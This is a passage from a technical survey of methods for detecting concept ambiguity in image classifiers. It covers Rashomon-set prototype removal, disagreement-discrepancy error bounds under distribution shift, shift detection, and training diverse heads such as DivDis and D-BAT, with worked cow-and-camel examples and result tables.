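| Retrain the last layer with a penalty on the removed prototypes | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

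Proto-RSet was about as accurate as retraining the last layer but guarantees that the removed weights are zero, whereas a penalty only discourages their use. ProtoPDebug was slightly more accurate on average but sometimes produced much less accurate networks.

The researchers had identified only 27 prototypes as clearly focused on a patch, so users removed about three times as many as necessary. The network had enough other prototypes to compensate. The validation pictures had no coloured squares, so the study measured how much the removals hurt performance but not how much they helped. The researchers could have measured the benefit by testing the networks on birds with another species' colour.

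### The prototype that could not be removed

The second case used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in seven diagnostic categories. The trained network had 21 prototypes. Donnelly and colleagues judged that ten of them either responded to skin outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, which left 12 prototypes and raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. When they tried to remove the tenth, the program warned that every head in the set used it.

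To check the warning, they deleted that prototype by hand, recomputed the set and repeated the other removals. Accuracy fell to 57.9%, so the warning was correct, but one case is not enough to estimate how often such warnings are wrong. We can check any warning exactly by refitting the head without the prototype and comparing its loss with the limit.

In these examples, the geometry of the set was enough to determine whether the labels required a suspected feature, but the answer also depends on which other features are available. Donnelly and colleagues added 25 new prototypes, taken from random patches of the training pictures. Nine of these showed mostly background. They could then remove those nine and all ten of the original targets, including the one that had seemed indispensable only because the original list lacked a good substitute. The final network had 27 prototypes and the same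 accuracy as the original.

The order of removals also matters, because each removal can use up some of the slack, as removing shape or background does in the ridge example. A larger slack makes more features dispensable. In the user study, Donnelly and colleagues raised the slack to 20% of the lowest loss because the planted squares made training loss a less reliable measure of performance.

A further limitation is that they had trained the backbone and the prototypes on the same task. If the labels fit both the animal and the background, training may produce features that describe the background well and the animal poorly. The background would then appear to be required, even though the labels themselves would have allowed either concept. (A later section discusses how the choice of representation can hide ambiguity.)

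A general-purpose pretrained network avoids this dependence on the labels, but its features don't have patches to inspect. Removing a single feature also does little if many carry information about the background. If we can find a direction v in feature space along which the background changes, we can instead require w·v = 0, so that moving along v doesn't change the score. By the same reasoning as before, this raises the loss by (ŵ·v)² / (2vᵀH⁻¹v). We can compare this increase with the slack, but the result depends on how well v captures changes in the background.

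### Changing the layers inside the network

Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSE*, do almost the opposite of Proto-RSet. They keep all the trained weights, including those of the last layer, and modify the signals that pass between layers. At many points in the network, they multiply each channel of the signal by a number γ and add a number β. A short vector z controls all these changes:

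γ = 1 + tanh(zW_γ), β = tanh(zW_β)

The matrices W_γ and W_β are random and stay fixed. Setting z to zero gives the original network, and any other z gives a variant of it without further training.

An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES searches for useful values of z. It draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, scores them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. The score rewards disagreement with the original network and penalises changes in training loss. Eerlings and colleagues keep the variants whose validation performance is close enough to the original's, then measure disagreement on separate test images.

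They tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), using a simple three-layer network for the digits and deeper convolutional networks for the others. Producing 640 candidates took the following times:

| Method | MNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVERSE | 3 min 16 s | 7 min 15 s | 8 min 42 s |
| Dropout | 1 min 57 s | 5 min 47 s | 6 min 30 s |
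| Retraining | 1 h 58 min | 8 h 16 min | 12 h 37 min |

With a two-dimensional z and the loosest of five tolerances, the ambiguity rate was roughly 20% on CIFAR-10, 10% on the X-rays and 1% on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network was right on only 75% of test images, so similarly accurate models could disagree on many of them. DIVERSE found more disagreement than dropout on most measures for MNIST and on all measures for CIFAR-10, but the X-ray results were mixed.

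Retraining usually found the most disagreement of all, as in the earlier comparison with dropout on large image networks.

A longer z should in principle allow more varied networks, but it also makes the search harder. On the two deeper networks, the search found no acceptable variants when z had 16 or more numbers. Acceptable variants may still exist when the search finds none, so DIVERSE can't give the kind of warning that Proto-RSet gives. Eerlings and colleagues also note that their variants may not differ in ways that people can interpret.

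In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to make the differences interpretable. Their networks first predict named attributes, such as "stripes" or "paws", and then use them to predict the class. They object that varying only the last layer explores a small part of the possible models, and that if the models share attribute detectors, any faulty detector affects them all. They keep a pretrained network frozen, add a separate set of small trainable modules to it for each of ten models, and penalise the models for predicting similar attributes.

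On photographs of 50 animal species with 85 attributes, the ten models' lists of their ten most important attributes included 59 different attributes in total, compared with 43 for ten separately retrained models. The lists from an ensemble with shared attribute detectors and separate last layers included only 33. Its training rewarded differences in the predicted classes rather than in the attributes, so its lower count may not be entirely due to the shared detectors.

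Training the ten models took 2.8 gigabytes of memory and 176 passes through the data, while retraining took 37 gigabytes and 34 passes. The models differed mainly in the network's deeper layers. But in DIVERSE, changes to the early and middle layers caused most of the disagreement, and some changes to late layers reduced it.

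## Searching for the head that disagrees most

Retraining a network finds conflicting predictions only by chance. With a linear head, we can instead train a second head solely to contradict the first. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use such a head to estimate how often a classifier could be wrong on new, unlabelled data.

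Like the discrepancy calculation that Marx and colleagues carried out with integer programming, DIS² searches for the single head that disagrees most often with a baseline. It differs in counting disagreements on unlabelled target data and in using ordinary gradient training, which can handle thousands of inputs and features but may miss the head that disagrees most.

### From disagreement to an error bound

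Write ε_S(h, h′) for the share of source inputs to which two classifiers h and h′ give different labels, and ε_T(h, h′) for the same share on target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference:

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

Let ĥ be the classifier we want to check, and let y* be the true labelling function, which gives every input its correct label. An error is a disagreement with y*, so the error of ĥ is ε_S(ĥ, y*) on source data and ε_T(ĥ, y*) on target data. Adding and subtracting the source error gives

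ε_T(ĥ, y*) = ε_S(ĥ, y*) + [ε_T(ĥ, y*) − ε_S(ĥ, y*)] = ε_S(ĥ, y*) + Δ(ĥ, y*)

This identity always holds, but we can't calculate its last term without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore replace y* with a critic, a linear head h′ that they train to make Δ(ĥ, h′) as large as possible. They assume that

Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h′)

Their reason is that they trained the critic to contradict ĥ, whereas nobody chose the true labels for that purpose. The critic's discrepancy only has to be at least as large as that of the true labelling function, which doesn't have to be linear.

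Under this assumption, the target error is at most the source error plus the critic's discrepancy. Measuring both on n_S held-out source inputs and n_T held-out target inputs adds a term for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ source error + Δ(ĥ, h′) + √((n_S + 4n_T) · log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random quantities is likely to be from its expected value. With δ = 0.01, the term adds 10.7 percentage points for 1,000 inputs of each kind and 3.4 points for 10,000 of each.

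Suppose ĥ is wrong on 5% of source inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 40% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 37 points, so the bound is 42% plus the sampling term. The critic's source error is at most three points higher than that of ĥ, so the critic belongs to what amounts to a Rashomon set with a slack of three points. However, DIS² does not fix the slack in advance. A critic may disagree with ĥ on more source inputs if this raises its disagreement on target inputs by a larger amount.

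### How to train the critic

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a network on the labelled source data, then fix its weights. Its last layer is the classifier ĥ.
2. Compute the network's features for the source and target inputs. As an alternative, keep only the logits, which are the scores that ĥ gives to each class.
3. Train a linear critic on these numbers. On source inputs, use the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the predictions of ĥ as labels. On target inputs, use a loss that rewards disagreement with ĥ.
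4. Repeat this from different starting weights and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
5. Add the source error, the discrepancy and the sampling term.

If ĥ assigns class y to a target input and the critic's scores are s, the disagreement loss is, up to a constant factor,

log(1 + exp(s_y − average score of the other classes))

The loss decreases as the critic's score for y falls relative to its scores for the other classes. With two classes, it is the logistic loss with the label reversed.

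Only the source error requires source labels, because the critic learns from the predictions of ĥ. This helps someone who has 100 labelled photographs and thousands of unlabelled ones from the same source. With 768 features and only 100 source photographs to match, a critic could contradict ĥ on the target photographs it trains on without learning anything that carries over to held-out photographs. Having to match ĥ on thousands of source photographs constrains the critic much more. But this also treats ĥ's predictions on the unlabelled source photographs as fixed, including any that the 100 labels left ambiguous.

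Rosenfeld and Garg normally fine-tuned the whole network on the source labels before freezing it, so their features, like Proto-RSet's, are not general-purpose.

### Comparison with HΔH-divergence

DIS² is based on an older measure, the HΔH-divergence, which depends on the largest difference between target and source disagreement for any pair of classifiers in a class H. (The Δ stands for symmetric difference, here the inputs on which the pair disagrees.) The divergence gives a bound that holds for every classifier in H at once, but searching over all pairs is often intractable, and the bound is usually too loose to be useful. DIS² fixes one member of the pair, ĥ, and searches only for the other.

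The cow and camel photographs illustrate the difference, using heads without a constant term. The source data again consist of cows on grass, (1, 1), and camels on sand, (−1, −1). Suppose half of the target photographs show cows on mostly sandy ground, (1, −0.5), and half show animals on grass that look slightly more like camels than cows, (−0.5, 1). The half-and-half head (0.5, 0.5) scores both kinds 0.25 and labels them "cow".

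The background head disagrees with the half-and-half head on the first kind, and the animal head disagrees with it on the second. No head that fits the source labels can disagree with it on both. The two target vectors add up to (0.5, 0.5), which is half the vector of a source cow. Any head that fits the source labels gives a source cow a positive score, so its scores on the two target vectors must add up to a positive number and can't both be negative. The largest discrepancy is therefore 0.5, and DIS² bounds the target error at 50%, ignoring sampling error. The half-and-half head's error is exactly 50% whether the labels meant the animal or the background.

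The animal and background heads, however, agree on all the source photographs and disagree on all the target photographs. This makes the HΔH bound 100%, even though we were not proposing to use either head.

### Results on 11 image benchmarks

Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS² on 11 collections of images in which the target data differ from the source data. The target images include tissue slides from other hospitals, satellite images from later years, and clip art instead of product photographs. They trained some networks on the source data alone and others with four methods that also use unlabelled target data.

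Average thresholded confidence (ATC), a rival method, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs below it equals the source error. It then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs below that threshold.

In the table, the mean error is the average difference between predicted and actual accuracy. A prediction is conservative if the actual target error is no higher than predicted. "Domain-adversarial" refers to two of the methods that use target data.

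| Method | Mean error, other features | Conservative | Mean error, domain-adversarial features | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIS², full features | 0.28 | 100% | 0.19 | 100% |
| DIS², logits | 0.15 | 98.9% | 0.09 | 75% |
| DIS², logits, no sampling term | 0.08 | 75.6% | 0.06 | 41.7% |
| ATC | 0.07 | 30% | 0.08 | 18.3% |

The bounds held almost every time on ordinary features, but they were loose. With full features, they averaged 28 percentage points above the actual error. Some of the looseness with logits comes from a few target datasets with small test sets. The smallest had 68 images, and at that size the sampling term alone is at least 18 points.

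ATC's estimates were closer, but they were too high 70% of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg also made ATC more cautious by subtracting a fixed amount, chosen using the other datasets, from its accuracy estimates. When they aimed for 95% coverage, 94.4% of the estimates were conservative and the mean error was 0.15, the same as for DIS² with logits. This simple correction therefore achieves much of what DIS² does. The main remaining difference is that when the estimates were too high, the corrected ATC overestimated accuracy by almost nine points on average and DIS² by only 0.1.

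A bound can hold even if its assumption is false, because the sampling term loosens the bound. Rosenfeld and Garg used the target labels to check the assumption itself on datasets with at least 500 target images. They could be practically certain that it held in 55.7% of cases with full features and 25.7% with logits. The check was inconclusive in the other cases.

### When the features hide the disagreement

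Domain-adversarial training changes a network so that a second classifier, the discriminator, cannot easily tell source features from target features. This also makes it difficult for a critic to achieve a large discrepancy.

To see why, suppose we guess that an input is from the source data whenever ĥ and the critic agree on it, and from the target data whenever they disagree. If the two kinds of input are equally common, the guess is right with probability

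½(1 − ε_S(ĥ, h′)) + ½ε_T(ĥ, h′) = (1 + Δ(ĥ, h′)) / 2

A critic with a discrepancy of 0.6 would yield a discriminator with 80% accuracy. If training has changed the features so that no such discriminator exceeds 60%, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.2. This limit does not apply to the true labels, which need not be a function of the features. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from their assumption, and coverage with logits did fall to 75%. When DIS² overestimated accuracy on these features, it did so by about five points on average, compared with ten for ATC.

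Giving the critic only logits can hide disagreement even without adversarial training. Suppose ĥ is the animal head (1, 0) and the target data consist of cows on sand and camels on grass. With both features available, the background head agrees with ĥ on every source photograph and disagrees on every target photograph, so the discrepancy is 1. If the critic can use only the score of ĥ, it can't distinguish a cow on sand from a cow on grass, because both score 1. It can't disagree with ĥ on one without disagreeing on the other, so the discrepancy drops to zero. If the true labels followed the background, ĥ would be wrong on every target photograph, but the bound on its error would be only the sampling term.

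A head with more classes outputs more logits, which can preserve more of the differences between inputs. Only one of the 11 benchmarks, the tissue slides, has two classes, so the 98.9% figure is weak evidence about two-class heads. Full features are safer for detecting concept ambiguity, although they give looser bounds.

Rosenfeld and Garg also reduced the features to their main principal components. The bounds became lower and eventually failed for many datasets. The critic's training gave a partial warning of this. With enough features, the critic quickly reached its highest agreement with ĥ on the source data, but with too few it improved slowly and unevenly. A score based on this pattern roughly tracked how far the bound was above or below the actual error.

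### Should only simple labelling functions count?

Rosenfeld and Garg's principle concerns the reasonably simple labelling functions that are approximately consistent with the source labels. If all of them imply that ĥ has low target error, then it is more likely that the error is low than that the true labelling function is very complex. For DIS², "simple" means linear in the features.

They argue that no method can bound the error on different data without some assumption. Other methods also rely on assumptions, but it is hard to tell when those will fail. They also cite earlier findings that a linear head on existing features can often be accurate on shifted data, which suggests that something close to the true labelling function is usually available to the critic.

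The main objection is that a concept's simplicity depends on the features. A linear classifier can easily represent "background" if the network has a feature for it, but cannot represent it if the network has discarded that information, whatever the labeler had in mind. A small discrepancy is therefore reassuring only if the features still distinguish the concepts the labeler might have meant.

The principle is also unsafe if someone chooses the target data to make the bound fail. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) altered target images by at most 4/255 of the pixel range to raise the classifier's error while reducing the critic's disagreement. On Entity13, a collection of objects in 13 classes, altering half of the images raised the actual error to 69.7%, above the DIS² bound of 44.9%.

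A large discrepancy raises a different problem, because the critic may not correspond to any concept. It could be like the head that treats grass as evidence against "cow". We can at least ask a person to label some of the target inputs on which the critic disagrees with ĥ.

### Training losses that miss the maximum

DIS² depends on finding a critic with nearly the largest possible discrepancy. Marchant and colleagues proved that, with more than two classes, the usual training losses can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic's form.

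Contradicting ĥ on an input x raises the discrepancy whenever r < 1, where r is the frequency of x in the source data divided by its frequency in the target data. But Marchant and colleagues calculated different thresholds for the critics that minimise the training losses. With K classes, the best critic under Rosenfeld and Garg's loss contradicts ĥ only if r < K/(2K − 2), and the best critic under an earlier loss by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan does so only if r < 1/(K − 1).

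With ten classes, x must therefore be more than 1.8 times as common in the target data as in the source data for the best critic to disagree with ĥ under the first loss, and more than nine times as common under the second. The cause is clearest in the second loss, which favors spreading probability evenly over all the classes other than y. If x is twice as common in the target data, the best critic gives y a probability of one third and each of the other nine classes 7.4%. The other classes have a combined probability of two thirds, but y is still the most likely single class, so the critic agrees with ĥ.

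With two classes, as in the animal-or-background example, both thresholds equal 1 and the problem does not arise. Training a linear critic with a smooth loss can still miss the largest discrepancy, for the reasons given earlier about convex losses and mistake counts.

Marchant and colleagues propose the disagreement loss

−log(1 − p_y)

where p_y is the critic's probability for y. They state that minimising it together with cross-entropy leads to the maximum discrepancy for any number of classes. With more than two classes, this guarantee has a gap. The loss depends only on p_y, so it doesn't matter how the critic divides the remaining probability. In the example above, p_y = ⅓ still gives the lowest loss, and a critic that spreads the other two thirds evenly still agrees with ĥ. In their proof, Marchant and colleagues treat a critic that predicts y as giving it a probability above one half,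 which is necessarily true only with two classes. The new loss thus allows the right answer, where the older ones can rule it out, but does not enforce it.

They repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's tests on 130 combinations of dataset and model, and the new loss produced the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. On domain-adversarial features, the number of failed bounds fell from 13 to 6.

A better search also produces looser bounds. The following results are for critics trained on logits, with unaltered target images:

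| Target data | Actual error | Bound with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Bound with the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with frost | 16.9% | 26.5% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100 with spatter | 30.0% | 84.2% | 100% |
| OfficeHome, real photographs | 24.6% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Entity13, other subtypes | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |

The new loss gave an uninformative bound of 100% for 7 of the 17 pairs of source and target data in this experiment, compared with 3 for the older loss. DIS² therefore looked tight partly because it failed to find the strongest disagreement. The only bound that failed, on Entity13, also came from the new loss, but Marchant and colleagues caution against comparing individual pairs because they ran each calculation only once.

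The new loss is algebraically identical to the one in D-BAT, a method for training diverse classifiers. Rosenfeld and Garg had already compared that loss with their own and found that theirs gave a slightly higher average discrepancy, although D-BAT's did very well on some datasets. Marchant and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Rosenfeld and Garg recommend training critics with both losses, choosing the better critic on one part of the held-out data, and measuring its discrepancy on another part, which still seems sensible.

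### When source and target data overlap

Target data often include inputs that could equally have come from the source, such as more cows on grass. DIS² rewards the critic for agreeing with ĥ on such inputs in the source data and for disagreeing with ĥ on them in the target data. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) argue that this conflict makes training unstable and leads to critics that disagree more than they should.

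They first train a domain classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, then multiply the disagreement loss on each target input by the classifier's predicted probability that the input is from the target. A cow on grass gets a low weight because it looks like a source photograph, while a cow on sand can get a high one. They leave the source loss unchanged, so it still pushes the critic to agree with ĥ where the source and target data overlap.

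On 4,000 artificial datasets, DIS² critics disagreed with ĥ more often on source data as the overlap grew, while the new critics did not. On real images, the weighting reduced the mean error from 0.153 to 0.119 with logits and from 0.284 to 0.254 with full features. The share of conservative predictions also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4% with logits and from 100% to 98.9% with full features. Mishra and Liu suspect that some failures occurred because the domain classifier overestimated the overlap.

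The method also assumes that ĥ makes no more errors on target inputs in the overlap than on source inputs there, which seems reasonable when both kinds of data follow the same labelling rule. Marchant and colleagues suggest that the faulty losses may partly cause the training instability. The two proposals have opposite effects on the bound, since a better loss tends to raise the discrepancy, while the weighting lowers it by excluding some disagreement as implausible.

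Mishra and Liu also extend the bound to cases where the labeling rule differs between the two domains. For example, "football" refers to different sports in British and American photo captions. They add a term λ, the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. Calculating λ requires target labels, so in practice they assume that both domains share a rule and set λ to zero.

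### Detecting a shift from ten inputs

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) present the Detectron, which tests whether new data differ from the training data in a way that could harm a classifier f. It trains a second classifier to fit the original labels but contradict f on a small set of unlabelled new inputs, then uses the disagreement between the two to decide. Each of the m new inputs has weight 1/(m + 1) in the loss, so contradicting f on all of them counts for less than fitting one more training example.

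They remove the inputs on which the new classifier disagrees with the original and train another on the rest, repeating this for up to five new classifiers in total. The test statistic is the share of new inputs on which at least one of these classifiers disagrees with the original. It therefore estimates an ambiguity rate, whereas DIS² looks for a single critic.

Some inputs are ambiguous even without a shift, so Ginsberg and colleagues set a baseline by repeating the procedure 100 times on unseen inputs from the original distribution. They report a shift if the disagreement on the new data exceeds 95% of the baseline results. A variant averages the probabilities from all the classifiers and measures the entropy of the average.

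The table shows how often the test detected a real shift, with a false alarm rate of 5%:

| Data | New inputs | Disagreement | Entropy | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, re-collected photographs | 10 | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10.1, re-collected photographs | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 10 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 50 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
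| Heart disease records | 10 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
| Heart disease records | 50 | 82% | 100% | 98% |

The advantage was largest for the tissue slides with only ten inputs. On the photographs, accuracy on the remaining inputs rose after each round, so the inputs that the new classifiers contradicted first tended to be ones f got wrong.

Marchant and colleagues repeated the heart disease test with five levels of severity instead of two classes. With ten new inputs, their loss raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.82 to 0.91. The area is the probability that a shifted sample has a higher test statistic than an unshifted one.

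Ginsberg and colleagues used neural networks and boosted decision trees, and their test could fail with linear heads on frozen features. A head on 768 features can fit 100 labels and still contradict the baseline f on hundreds of new inputs. The disagreement rate would then be 100% on both shifted and unshifted inputs, and the test would detect nothing. Ginsberg and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained for too long, so they stop training if accuracy on held-out source data drops by more than 5%. For a linear head, limiting the weight norm would serve the same purpose, because the test would then measure how easily a head can contradict f instead of whether it can do so at all.

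## Training heads to disagree on unlabelled data

Several methods published in 2022 and 2023 train heads to disagree on unlabelled data and treat each head as a possible meaning of the labels. The previous section used a second head only to show how wrong the first could be. These methods instead produce a handful of classifiers that a person can inspect one by one, and use a little extra information, such as a label for one image of a cow on sand, to choose between them.

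### DivDis: independent predictions

DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, puts several linear heads on top of one shared network. It trains the network together with the heads, so the features are not frozen. Every head must fit the labelled source data, and every pair of heads should give statistically independent predictions on unlabelled target data. Two heads are independent if knowing one head's answer doesn't help us guess the other's. DivDis measures dependence by the mutual information

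MI(f₁, f₂) = KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) · p(ŷ₂) )

where p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) is how often each pair of answers occurs over a batch of target inputs, and p(ŷ₁) · p(ŷ₂) is how often it would occur if the heads answered independently. The full loss is

Σ cross-entropy + λ₁ Σ MI + λ₂ Σ KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) )

The last term discourages a head from giving every target input the same label. The expected class shares p(y) usually come from the source data.

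Maximising disagreement could produce a head that reverses the other head's prediction on every target input while relying on the same feature. DivDis penalises such a pair because each prediction determines the other, which gives the pair the highest possible mutual information.

To choose a head, DivDis ranks the target inputs by how much the heads' probabilities differ. A person labels the few top-ranked inputs, and DivDis selects the head that gets the most of them right. Labelling random target inputs also works but wastes labels on inputs where the heads agree. A person can also choose without any target labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions that each head responds to.

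The paper's experiments mostly use two heads and 16 labels. Several use datasets altered so that an unintended attribute predicts every source label. In Waterbirds-CC, for example, all the waterbirds appear on water and all the landbirds on land. Accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 82.4% for DivDis and 7.0% for ordinary training, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The ordinary network had learned to classify by background, so it misclassified most birds in the unusual setting.

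A control experiment suggests the disagreement term is essential. Training two networks independently and then choosing between them in the same way gave only 36.0%, because both had learned nearly the same rule.

DivDis with four target labels also did better than two alternatives that used 128. One of these, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains a network normally and then refits its last layer on the target labels. The comparison isn't quite even, because DivDis also trained on a large set of unlabelled target images.

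The method didn't always do better than ordinary training. On a set of celebrity photographs in which wavy hair always went with high cheekbones, its worst-group accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training.

### D-BAT: one disagreement at a time

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT, which trains whole networks one after another. The first network h₁ learns from the labels in the ordinary way. The second, h₂, must also fit the labels, but its loss includes an agreement penalty on each unlabelled input:

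A = −log( p₁(cow) · p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) · p₂(cow) )

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two answers differ if we draw one from each network's predicted probabilities. A weight α scales this penalty. If h₁ is certain of class y, the penalty becomes −log(1 − p_y), the loss that Marchant and colleagues later recommended for DIS². A third network would have to disagree with both earlier ones.

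Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both networks at once was unstable. It also tended to lose the simplest classifier, which may well be the right one.

On frozen features, a D-BAT step for a linear head reduces to logistic regression if we treat the predictions of h₁ as certain. We add the unlabelled photographs to the training set, give each the opposite of the label that h₁ predicts, and weight them by α. The problem is convex, and a penalty on large weights gives it a single solution. The mutual information in DivDis is not convex, because swapping the two heads leaves it unchanged, but averaging a solution with its swapped copy produces two identical heads, whose mutual information is high. The heads that DivDis finds can therefore depend on the starting weights even when the features are frozen.

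Pagliardini and colleagues deliberately avoided a shared pretrained network, arguing that any feature it had already discarded would be lost to every head.

Agree to Disagree tests D-BAT on three fully confounded datasets. One contains handwritten digits in which each digit always has the same colour. The other two join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture, of clothing in one dataset and of a vehicle in the other, so that both halves predict the label. Ordinary networks learned the colour in the first dataset and the digit in the other two, and scored little better than chance when only the other feature was informative. The second D-BAT network usually learned that other feature.

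Pagliardini and colleagues chose between the two networks by comparing their accuracy on a validation set in which the easy feature was random. They therefore had labelled examples of the kind that resolves the ambiguity. They did not test how few would have been enough.

### Independent or opposite predictions?

The two methods can disagree about which second head is best. In the cow example, suppose the animal feature *a* and the background feature *g* vary evenly between −1 and 1. Both are positive for the training cows and negative for the training camels. The first head classifies by the background feature. The table compares two possible second heads that both fit every training label.

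| Unlabelled photographs | Second head | Disagreement with the first | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cows on sand and camels on grass | Animal | 100% | 1 |
| Only cows on sand and camels on grass | Half and half | 50% | 0 |
| All four combinations equally often | Animal | 50% | 0 |
| All four combinations equally often | Half and half | 25% | 0.19 |

Minimising the mutual information selects the animal head when the unlabelled photographs are evenly mixed, but the half-and-half head when they all show unusual combinations. Pagliardini and colleagues used a similar example to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure. They also noted that it requires a large batch of inputs, whereas their own penalty is a sum over single inputs.

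*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* proves these results about mutual information for a sequential version of DivDis. It also concludes that with evenly mixed data, D-BAT's second head becomes the exact reverse of the first. Such a head would mislabel every training example, so the conclusion holds only if the agreement penalty outweighs the training loss. With a linear head on frozen features, we can easily prevent this reversal by restricting the search to the Rashomon set. Within that set, the animal head has the most disagreement in both cases.

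Two heads that always make opposite predictions on the unlabelled data may have learned two different concepts, or one concept and its reversal. The predictions on those data are the same in both cases. Only the requirement to fit the training labels rules out the reversal, and it is not enough if a head can separate unlabelled inputs from training inputs, because the head can then fit the labels and reverse the concept only on the unlabelled data.

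### Independent directions in feature space

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, compared the models' gradients instead of their answers. A model's input gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. If we add a little random noise to an input, the two models' scores have a correlation of cos φ, where φ is the angle between their gradients. The mutual information between the scores is −½ ln(1 − cos²φ), which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. The method therefore adds cos²φ to the loss for each pair of models at each training input.

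A linear head's gradient equals its weight vector at every input, so the heads only need perpendicular weights. This requirement is too weak by itself. For example, the heads (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.71), where the third feature is graininess, are perpendicular but give identical scores to every photograph without grain.

The remedy, which Teney and colleagues call the on-manifold constraint, is to make the models use only directions in which real data vary. They fit either principal component analysis or a variational autoencoder (a type of neural network) to unlabelled images, then penalise the part of each gradient that the fitted model cannot reproduce. For linear heads, they could instead project the weights onto the main principal components and require the projections to be perpendicular. If graininess never varies, the two heads above both project to (0.5, 0.5), so they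 no longer count as independent.

In the original cow example with two features, the perpendicular pair of heads with the smallest weights that fits the photographs is the animal head (1, 0) and the background head (0, 1). This result depends on the scale of the features. If the background feature were twice as large, the smallest such pair would be (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6), each of which mixes the two concepts. These heads still disagree about the cow on sand, with scores of 0.2 and −1.4, so their disagreement could still be used to choose the right photograph to show a person.

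Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicts the label in the training data. Models trained the standard way learned to use only one of the four, a handwritten digit. With perpendicular gradients alone, the researchers needed 128 or more models to learn much beyond the digit, but eight were enough when they added the on-manifold constraint.

The next table gives the main results on fully confounded data. The figures for the first three datasets are worst-group accuracies. The collage figures are averages over four tests. Each test makes one of the four pictures informative and uses the best model for that picture.

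| Method and data | Representation | Models or heads | Labels used to choose | Standard training | Chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, Waterbirds-CC | Trained | 2 | 16 | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| DivDis, open mouth or lipstick | Trained | 2 | 16 | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| DivDis, text with negation words | Trained | 2 | 16 | 22.8% | 71.5% |
| DivDis, digit and vehicle | Trained | 2 | 1 | about 50% | over 75% |
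| D-BAT, coloured digits | Trained | 2 | Validation set | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| D-BAT, digit and clothing | Trained | 2 | Validation set | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| D-BAT, digit and vehicle | Trained | 2 | Validation set | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Teney and colleagues, collages | Trained from pixels | 8 | Full test labels | 62.5% | 76.2% |
| Teney and colleagues, collages | Frozen ResNet-18 | 4 to 24 | Full test labels | 62.6% | 85.8% in one run |

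Only the last row uses frozen features, and the classifier there is a small neural network rather than a linear head.

Teney and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen features for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals. The features came from a network that other researchers had trained on the same task, and the unintended cues were not fully confounded with the labels. Refitting the head from new random seeds gave almost the same accuracy, as expected for a convex problem. Twelve heads with perpendicular, on-manifold weights varied widely in accuracy, and the best reached 81.6% on slides from a new hospital, compared with 68.4% for the standard head.

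The frozen features therefore contained information that transferred better to the new hospital than the information the standard head used. After two further refinements, the gain ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 percentage points across ten networks that differed only in their random seeds.

These gains depend on using the test labels to pick the best head. Teney and colleagues found that ranking the heads on just 1% of the test images, slightly under 1,000, would have given almost the same order. Labelling that many images is feasible in many settings, but DivDis used only 16 labels.

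### Project and Probe: blending the candidates

*Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses only linear layers on top of frozen pretrained features. It first learns a series of directions in feature space from labelled source data. Each direction must predict the source labels as well as possible while being perpendicular to all the earlier ones. It then scores a few labelled target examples along these directions and fits a new linear classifier to the scores.

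The final classifier combines the directions, so no single direction has to match the intended concept. In the two-feature cow example, the first direction is the half-and-half head, (1, 1), and the second must be (1, −1). The second direction gives every training photograph a score of zero, so it predicts nothing by itself. Adding it to the first direction gives the animal head, and subtracting it gives the background head. One labelled photograph of a cow on sand is enough to determine whether to add or subtract.

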